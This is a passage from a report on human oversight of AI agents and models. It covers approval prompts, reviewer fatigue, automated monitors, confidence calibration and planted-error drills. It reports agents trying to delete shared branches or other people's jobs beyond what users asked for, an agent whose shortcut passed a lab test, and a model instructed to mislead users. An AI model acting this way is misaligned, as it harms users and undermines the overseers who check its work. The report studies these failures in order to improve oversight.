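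Teaching people how an AI system works is different from teaching them where it fails, and may even lead them to miss more errors. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical phrases. Those who had learned how the assistant worked understood it better and found it easier to use than those who had learned only what it did, but they also left more grammatical errors in their letters. The sample is small, but perhaps the explanation made the assistant seem more trustworthy.

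General knowledge of AI has not helped people much to judge their own results either. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes an experiment in which people performed better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said AI literacy may be very technical without helping people work well with AI. Similarly, doctors who completed the course in Pakistan still lost accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong.

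### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Overseers also need to recognise when a strange-looking output is right. The best evidence that people can learn this comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in its play that were new to people.

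Researchers searched the internal calculations of the chess program AlphaZero for patterns linked to its choice of moves, and kept those they could teach to another program through examples. They then chose positions that clearly illustrated the idea behind each pattern and gave them to four top grandmasters. The players first tried to solve some positions alone, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

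Four players are too few to predict how much others would gain, and solving selected positions is easier than recognising when to use an idea in a real game. The result still matters because grandmasters had the least left to learn from ordinary teaching. It suggests that some of what looks wrong to an expert reflects knowledge the expert can learn.

Chess makes this kind of teaching unusually easy. The rules never change, a program can produce as many examples as the teacher wants, and strong engines can check whether a surprising move works. AlphaZero is also so much better than its students that they can safely assume it is right. A doctor who studied a language model's surprising treatment plans could not assume they were right, and might have to wait months to find out whether a plan worked. If some were wrong, the doctor would learn the model's mistakes along with its insights. Computer-checked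 proofs and programs with thorough tests are closer to chess, because a learner can find out quickly whether an unfamiliar step is correct.

### Fluent wording and misplaced confidence

Most users receive no training and judge an answer partly by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which researchers can calculate from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers someone is 90% sure of are right.

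The models' internal confidence was much better calibrated than the confidence of people who read their standard explanations. For multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

When the researchers adjusted the explanations to express more or less doubt according to the model's internal confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the true success rate. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a standard warning on every answer could not have achieved.

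The method only works if the model's confidence is informative, and the evidence on newer models is mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, so their stated confidence varies less than it should. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its chance of success, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

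If a model overstated its confidence by a constant amount, an interface could easily correct this by lowering every confidence figure by that amount. Correction is much harder when a model reports the same confidence for its right and wrong answers.

Models that reason step by step may provide a better signal. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) examined what such models write before they answer and found that when the text near the end expressed more doubt than confidence, the final answer was consistently wrong. Users often read only the polished answer, so an interface that also showed this doubt could be useful to them.

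AI models' confidence estimates may be least reliable in long tasks, where overseers would need them most. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models grew more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. A person who approves an agent's later actions because the agent reports that all is going well would be relying on its estimate when it is least accurate.

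## Approving the actions of AI agents

People who supervise a coding agent often judge its later actions one at a time, before each takes effect. The developer gives the agent a goal in plain language, such as fixing a fault in a program. A language model turns the goal into a plan, and connected software lets it read and edit files, run commands and use outside services. The model receives the result of each step and chooses the next. Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the user hands over the choice of method as well as the work.

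### What an approval prompt shows

Before taking an action that might do harm, the agent stops and shows the user an approval prompt. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the prompt contains the command to be run or the change to be made to a file. The user can approve it, refuse it, or turn off the prompt for such commands in the future.

The text of a command may not show why it is dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work within a project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Developers run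 commands like these every day, so to spot the danger, the user had to compare the command with the original request and know what it would affect.

An action can also do harm that never appears in the finished code, for instance by exposing a password. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who knew of none. Perhaps the heaviest users hear of more incidents and also face more prompts. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts and cannot establish whether this is the reason, but it gives no sign that knowing about the danger makes people check actions more carefully.

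### Why a high approval rate proves little

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of whole plans, however, when the agent presented them for approval.

An overseer with a high approval rate may still be careful, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, even a perfect overseer approves 99.9% of prompts.

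The figure for plans shows that users do push back when they have an opinion about what the agent proposes. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring a different approach, so the two rejection rates do not measure the same thing. Approving a plan also does not guarantee what the agent will do next. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with experienced developers, describes how they set limits and plan with the agent before it starts work. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers tended to assume that the agent would do what its plan said.

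Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad, such as one allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. If frequent prompts lead people to turn them off, a dangerous command may run without anyone reviewing it.

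Some tools try to learn from a user's past approvals which actions the user is happy to allow. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. A tool that learned from a tired user's approvals would stop asking about actions the user had approved without reading.

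### One dangerous command among safe ones

To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. They also gave the same commands to an automated check, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

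The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check blocked 89%. The published counts also show how far their mistakes overlapped:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either the tester or the check objected to would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%. The testers caught just 5% of the commands that the check missed, a smaller share than they caught of the rest. A second checker adds little if both tend to miss the same things.

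Catch rates also fell during a session. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit or tiredness could explain the drop, but part of it may come from differences between the testers, because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

Anthropic was about to make the automated check the default for many customers, and the study supported that change. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study provides little evidence about any individual or about how people behave after discovering a mistake.

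Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Without that false alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′ or tell whether the testers were bad at recognising danger or approved nearly everything. But the catch rate is so low that even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose which mode to use and an AI model graded the harm.

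The automated check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Users can judge that better because they know what they meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

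If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then has to take over without recent practice, like the plant operators Bainbridge described.

### Checks that miss the fault

Reading more carefully is not always enough. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed a hidden fault in an agent's code had usually done some checking. The researchers recorded what the 36 participants did in 71 tasks where the faulty code passed the automatic checks:

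| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, for a total of 28.

Participants most often failed because they checked the agent's work but did not check anything relevant to the fault. In one task, the agent wrote a program to add up a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge. Some people asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In five tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the fault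 but did not see what it meant.

Participants improved after they saw how their first three programs had performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, while their confidence hardly changed. They did extra checking equally often in both rounds but were better at recognising a fault in the second. The feedback may have taught them this, but every participant received it, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of practice.

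The researchers also looked for outward signs of good oversight. Participants spent more of the task not typing when they fixed a fault (62%) than when they missed it (43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Neither eye movements nor smartwatch measurements reliably distinguished the two cases. Judging overseers by how busy they look could therefore reward the wrong people.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces should state what a passed test shows, point out requirements that nobody has tested, and help users design a test that could expose a fault, but they have not tested these ideas. Participants fixed 8% of the faults in one short task and 75% in another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which faults were chosen.

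### When refusing takes more work

A user can approve an agent's action with one click, but refusing it may mean working out what the agent should do instead. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, along with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each, and judged whether the figure was right. Half of the participants also had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure.

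The extra work made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, so accuracy barely changed, at 68% with the extra work and 66% without it. In signal detection terms, people mainly changed their criterion, requiring more evidence before objecting. This made little overall difference when both kinds of mistake were equally bad. It would be harmful when people review an agent's commands, because approving a command that wrongly deletes a database does far more harm than refusing a safe one.

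Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

Participants caught 82% of the errors that involved a mistyped number, which they could find by comparing the figure with the table, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Many dangerous commands resemble the second kind of error, because the user has to know what the command will do in a particular system.

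The study suggests that refusing a command should be about as easy as approving it, though its participants were not developers and it did not involve agents. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users refuse a single action without ruling out the agent's whole approach. A user who dislikes one command could then stop it without planning the rest of the task.

### How often to ask

More approval prompts give people more chances to catch a dangerous command, but they also use up attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, an automated guard scores each action's risk. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a human reviewer, who becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews.

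In the model, a reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After *n* reviews, where *n* is greater than C, the chance of catching one is

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − C)

with a minimum of 0.2. If the capacity is 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews and only 20% after 65. Lowering the threshold sends more dangerous actions to the reviewer, but it also wears the reviewer out sooner. Turan ran the model on 125 actions:

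| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, reviewing everything was less safe than reviewing about two-thirds of the actions.

This is a simulation, not a trial with people. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to human reviewers. The percentages are also a poor guide to practice because two-thirds of the 125 actions needed a person to approve or block them, whereas most actions in ordinary use are routine. The model starts with a perfect reviewer, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

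A rough calculation with the testers' catch rates shows how much asking less often might help. Suppose agents propose 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. One company shows all of them to its reviewers, who catch 5% of the dangerous ones. Another uses a filter to select a tenth of the commands, which include 90 of the dangerous ones, and its less tired reviewers catch 17% of those:

| | Show every command | Show a tenth |
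|---|---|---|
| Commands shown | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous commands shown | 100 | 90 |
| Dangerous commands caught | 5 | about 15 |
| Dangerous commands approved | 95 | about 75 |
| Dangerous commands that run without review | 0 | 10 |

The second company catches three times as many dangerous commands with a tenth of the prompts, although ten dangerous commands run without anyone seeing them. The filter does not have to be very good. Reviewers who see only a tenth of the commands catch more than those who see everything, as long as that tenth contains more than about 29% of the dangerous ones (5 ÷ 17). If the tenth were chosen at random, reviewers would catch fewer than two dangerous commands, which is worse than if they saw everything.

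No experiment has tested whether reviewers using such a system would still catch 17% of the dangerous commands they see. They might catch more, since dangerous commands would make up 9% of the prompts instead of 1%. But if the rate stayed at 17%, about 85 of the 100 dangerous commands would still get through, so asking less often would not by itself make human review reliable.

The filter can account for how easily someone could undo an action. When its automated check is on, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without going through the check. The agent can edit files inside the project the same way, because developers can restore earlier versions. The check reviews commands and actions outside the project. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar division in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation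 before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

Developers seem to want limits of this kind. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were that agents' actions should be restricted, visible or reversible.

Letting users write the rules themselves may not work as well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on an automated review, and others wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The written rules stopped fewer of the actions that went too far than either alternative did. People had also explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far, so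 asking them each time was not a reliable safeguard either.

### Proposals for a better approval process

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents around the limits of human attention. Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draws on earlier research and reports no new experiments. They warn that poor oversight could also make later agents harder to supervise. If a company treats approval as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce confident, oversimplified summaries. The risk is plausible, but the paper does not show that this has happened.

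Some of its proposals slow the user down at important moments. An agent could ask what assumption an approval depends on, or have users record their own view before they see its recommendation. Other proposals reduce the number of decisions, for example by letting the agent finish a piece of work and present all the changes together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and assign approvals to someone who does not benefit from the output. They could also plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them.

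The evidence for these measures is uneven. In one trial, American doctors who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's did no better than those who saw the AI's first, although the trial contained no planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the metric without reviewing any better.

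One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with AI agents did not help people in their study find hidden faults. But Wu and colleagues cite records of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often and interrupted the agent more often. These users may have replaced routine approval with closer attention to the work as a whole, though the records don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

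Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is of little use unless people can tell when to press it. In a biology laboratory they studied, an agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies. It used the speed of one fly, which happened to be close to the average. The result passed the laboratory's test, and the researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

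A full record of the agent's work may be too long to help. When researchers asked another system, made up of five agents, a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few signs that the overseer can interpret quickly. In the same laboratory, a researcher checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The lines should move in opposite directions, so he could see at a glance if the agent was analysing the wrong data. The plot would not reveal some errors, such as labels that were one video frame out of place.

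### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

Better displays may not help if overseers see no point in the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Many tried to check every test, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or answers where they expected the AI to be weak.

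Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. They did this afterwards, so they did not have to approve each answer before a student saw it. They soon found the work repetitive, with one calling it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", and doubted that their comments made any difference.

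In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control and found the work more interesting |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Tutors felt more like part of a community |
| An inbox with feedback on their comments | Tutors valued it but wanted feedback more often |
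| A change to the assistant's instructions, based on their comments | Tutors welcomed it but wanted to see such effects continuously |
| A way to send messages to students | Some used it to correct problems directly, but students could not reply |
| A way to save conversations for later | Tutors discussed it little, though one used it to get advice from colleagues |

After the changes, all but one of the tutors rated their own mastery of the work higher. But most still found the work repetitive, and all but one rated their connection with other people the same or lower. The researchers suggest that sharing conversations may have made tutors more aware of how little contact they had with students.

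The tutors also still doubted their impact when they used the new interface. The researchers had updated the assistant only once, so most comments had no visible effect. The tutors also lacked an agreed standard for the assistant's behaviour. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and wanted the opposite in another. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but the people responsible for the course have to decide how much help the assistant should give.

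Eight tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, which is too little data to show how much each change helped. The study also did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes. Their opinions of the interface cannot replace that measurement, since the pilots who preferred a new attitude display had read it no more accurately than the old one.

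## Planted errors in airport screening and in AI-assisted work

Measuring what share of an AI system's mistakes an overseer catches requires knowing where the mistakes are. An employer can arrange this by planting known errors in the work. Airports have long planted pictures of weapons in X-ray images of luggage, both to test screeners and to make weapons appear more often, because people are more likely to miss a target that rarely appears.

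### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects:

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that there was nothing to find. Wolfe's team repeated the test in 2007 with X-ray images of baggage. People missed 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and 46% when only 2% did.

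Detection may be worse still for the rarest targets. In the game Airport Scanner, players search bags for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had little practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference.

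People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a weapon from a hairdryer, or because they want more evidence before they say "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, and its results support the second explanation. When targets were rare, people's criterion for saying "yes" became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller, but people almost certainly do become stricter.

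Inattention may also cause misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Someone who answers "no" without really looking catches fewer targets and raises fewer false alarms, which can look partly like a stricter criterion for answering "yes".

Professional screeners also detect threats less well when threats are rare. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues showed American screeners five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

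The benefit of such a burst of threats wears off within a few dozen images (Chen and Howe, 2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*), so an employer who wants it to last has to keep planting targets.

### Fictitious weapons in real bags

Airports plant fake threats using threat image projection, or TIP. The software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the machine immediately reveals that it was fake. The software also records the result.

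*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that under European Union rules, screeners who find too few of the planted threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. The United States has a similar monthly rule, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport screening, also uses the results to improve the images. It may replace an image that nearly everyone spots, and it reviews one that many people miss in case it is unrealistically hard.

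The system depends on airports keeping records. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports reported no TIP results in 2013, so the TSA could not be sure that weaker screeners there were being retrained.

The effect of feedback depends on which pictures it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even less willing to report a target when they received feedback on every picture, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. TIP gives feedback on the planted threats, so screeners mostly learn from it that threats do turn up.

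There is little public evidence of how much threat image projection (TIP) improves detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Catchpole and others in which detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said TIP made the work more engaging. Such findings are hard to check because the American performance data are secret.

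### Which threats people get better at finding

Becker and colleagues tested the principle on students, who looked for a letter T among similar shapes. In one part of the first experiment, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In another part, the researchers scattered among the 250 another 50 displays that all contained a T, and a red circle marked the T after the student answered. With these extra displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very rare.

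In later experiments, the students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers planted one letter more often than the other. The results of one experiment with 81 students show how much this mattered:

| | Found without planted letters | Found with planted letters |
|---|---|---|
| The letter in 80% of the planted displays | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| The letter in 20% of the planted displays | 66.9% | 69.9% |

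The gain in the bottom row could be due to chance. In another experiment, students who saw only one of the two letters in the planted displays became no better at finding the other.

Eye tracking suggested that this happened because students had become better at looking for the letter they had been seeing most, without searching more thoroughly. When the researchers planted letters, students looked sooner at shapes that resembled that letter, but they did not examine more of the shapes.

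The benefit can extend to targets that resemble the planted ones. In the 2007 baggage experiments, planted guns and knives helped people find different guns and knives. Chen and Howe report that people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. But searching for a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

It is less clear whether planted targets raise d′ or just make people say "yes" more often. In the 2007 experiments, bursts of threats raised both catches and false alarms and left d′ about the same, but in 2013 they raised d′ among the professional screeners. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but their task left little room for them, because a T is easy to tell from the other shapes once someone looks straight at it. At an airport, a false alarm means searching a bag, so planted targets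 may be worth using even if they just make screeners say "yes" more often.

Planting targets also takes up time that people could use for other checks. Chen and Howe compared two ways of using the same number of readings. In one, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person read each image and the remaining readings were used for planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With planted targets, people caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in d′. They also took longer to clear an image (in the first experiment, an average of 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5). About 14 people read images under each method, and none were radiologists, but Chen and Howe did not think the results justified a clinical trial.

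Another approach is to train people without a list of threats. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of safe item instead, and could then search simulated bags effectively. Someone who knows what belongs in a bag may notice a dangerous object that no trainer thought of.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for people who work with AI. In a reliance drill, the organisation deliberately makes an AI system give a wrong answer and checks whether the user notices. The aim is to find people who over-rely on AI, meaning they follow it on problems they would solve better alone.

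Their main example is an AI that drafts doctors' emails to patients. Doctors can edit each draft or send it unchanged, and a busy doctor may send it without reading it properly.

| Step | What happens in the email example |
|---|---|
| Decide how to impair the AI | Doctors can write reliable medical advice themselves, so the planted error is a small but important medical mistake |
| Assess the risk | Most emails are not urgent, doctors can suspend the drills, and the software can block sending during a drill |
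| Run the drill | One draft in every thousand contains a planted mistake, and a doctor who tries to send it fails |
| Check for harm | Investigators watch for side effects and explain the drills to doctors who find them unwarranted |
| Correct over-reliance | The doctor learns of the mistake immediately, and if many doctors fail, the organisation can run a course |

An investigator can write the errors by hand or instruct the AI to produce them. In a deliberately silly demonstration, Hunter and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to mislead the user, and it explained convincingly that the average person has three hearts. For work such as nuclear command and control, they would run drills only in a training environment separate from live systems.

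People who keep failing drills would first get a warning, then a course on techniques such as checklists. If many people fail, the organisation might add more safeguards to the decision or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI.

At a rate of one draft in a thousand, the drills could show whether a department has a problem long before they could identify which doctors do. A doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails each working day would face about 12 drills a year. If the doctor caught 6 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%, which is too uncertain to justify sending anyone on a course. If a department of 20 such doctors caught 120 out of 240, the range would narrow to between about 44% and 56%.

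Planting one email in a thousand would probably not do much to keep doctors alert either, because it would hardly change their sense of how common mistakes are. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, by comparison, one display in six was planted.

The drills also don't measure false alarms, so a doctor who rewrites every draft from scratch passes them all. Hunter and colleagues recognise that people may overreact to a drill by rejecting good advice, and suggest a conversation afterwards to prevent this. An organisation could also count how often doctors change drafts that were already correct.

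### Mistakes that nobody thought to plant

Planted errors tend to be the kind that people already expect, because someone has to choose them. If a hospital plants wrong doses, its doctors may learn to check doses and still overlook a missing test. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI treatment plans were omissions like this, which an instruction to insert a false statement would never produce.

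Organisations can widen the range of planted errors by copying real failures, including omissions and errors in parts of the task that look easy. This would help people catch strange failures that have happened before, but after a model update the collection may no longer match the mistakes the system makes. Varying the errors should also help people handle new combinations of familiar problems, as it did for pilots, although those pilots were not measurably better at handling an unrelated failure.

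Drills that contain only wrong answers could also teach people to reject anything odd. To prevent this, an organisation could add outputs that look wrong but are right and count how often people overrule them. Hunter and colleagues note that such tests are possible in theory, but their email example does not include them.

There is little evidence yet that drills change how people work with AI. A limited search found no trials of this from 2025 or 2026. Hunter and colleagues only outline a trial, in which about 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and an early drill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors but don't test them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also recommends them without a test, arguing that reviewers need varied, planted faults to stay vigilant. It relies on the earlier finding that people became more watchful when an automated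 system's reliability varied.

Two recent experiments come close to isolating the effect of a drill, but neither does. Anthropic's 1,053 testers each faced only one planted command. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues found more hidden faults after feedback, but they had also had more practice by then.

### Deception, trust and spotting the drill

Staff may object to an employer who tricks them. Hunter and colleagues accept that constant testing could make people anxious, and that some might switch to an outside AI system that has no drills. They recommend monitoring these effects and explaining how drills support safety.

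The employer can also tell staff about the drills without saying when they will happen. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets and their purpose, because they did not think a hospital could deceive its radiologists. The participants still caught more of the real targets.

Users might also trust an AI less if they know it sometimes misleads them on purpose. This should matter little if only one draft in a thousand contains a planted error, because current systems make far more mistakes of their own. The safeguards may be a bigger danger. If the software stops every planted mistake before it reaches a patient, doctors could come to expect it to stop the real ones too. Scheduling drills away from emergencies is sensible, but staff could learn that they don't need to look for planted errors when they are busy. Nobody has tested either effect.

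People can also learn to recognise a drill. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from their own airport. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). The screeners knew that every image contained a planted threat and had just learned what flaws to look for, so they would probably notice fewer of these problems at work. But the airport's 88% detection rate for planted threats may overstate how well its screeners would find a real bomb.

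The TSA had a similar problem with a separate programme, in which people carried forbidden items through checkpoints. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had in the tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, staff said it was hard to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. The gap between the two sets of results narrowed after headquarters began discussing the contractor's findings with local managers more often.

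## Which human-factors findings carry over to AI supervision

Airports have tested their screeners with fake threats for years. Most companies that use AI agents have no such experience and have to borrow findings from other fields. AI systems differ from reactors, cockpits and airport checkpoints in ways that make some of these findings more useful and others less useful.

### The cases side by side

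| Case | What was counter-intuitive | Time to act | Agreed correct action | What training achieved | What redesign achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The water level rose while the reactor was losing water | Hours | Leave the emergency pumps running | Operators later failed about 1.1% of critical simulator tasks, with no comparison group | Plants changed displays and procedures together, so there is no separate figure |
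| Cockpit attitude display | The horizon line slopes the opposite way from the wings | Seconds | Level the wings | Wrong-way rolls fell from 39% to none by the fourth try; nobody tested whether this lasted | Extra visual cues gave no gain |
| Air France 447 | The stall warning stopped when the nose went up | About a minute | Lower the nose | In a different emergency, 9 of 10 pilots landed on the runway after varied practice and 2 of 10 after predictable practice | Investigators proposed clearer alerts, with no measured effect |
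| Partly automated cars | A car that almost never made mistakes drove at an obstacle | Seconds | Brake or steer | Instructions did not prevent crashes (28% of drivers crashed) | Nobody crashed in a similar test with a request to take over |
| Collision warnings | The order could contradict the pilot's eyes or the controller | Seconds | Obey the order | Pilots with realistic, unannounced practice reported ignoring fewer orders | Logic designed for unpredictable pilots halved simulated near collisions |
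| Airport screening | Real threats almost never appear | Seconds | Search the bag | Novices who learned what safe items look like could search bags effectively | In a student experiment, detection of the most often planted target rose from 70.5% to 78.9% |
| Doctors with AI advice | Wrong advice looked well supported | Minutes | Sometimes disputed | Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course still did worse with flawed advice | Accuracy cues raised reasoning scores by 7.6 points |
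| Coding agents | A dangerous command looked like an ordinary one | As long as the user likes | Depends on what the user meant | With feedback and practice, people fixed 51% of hidden faults instead of 28% | An automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while testers refused 13.6% |

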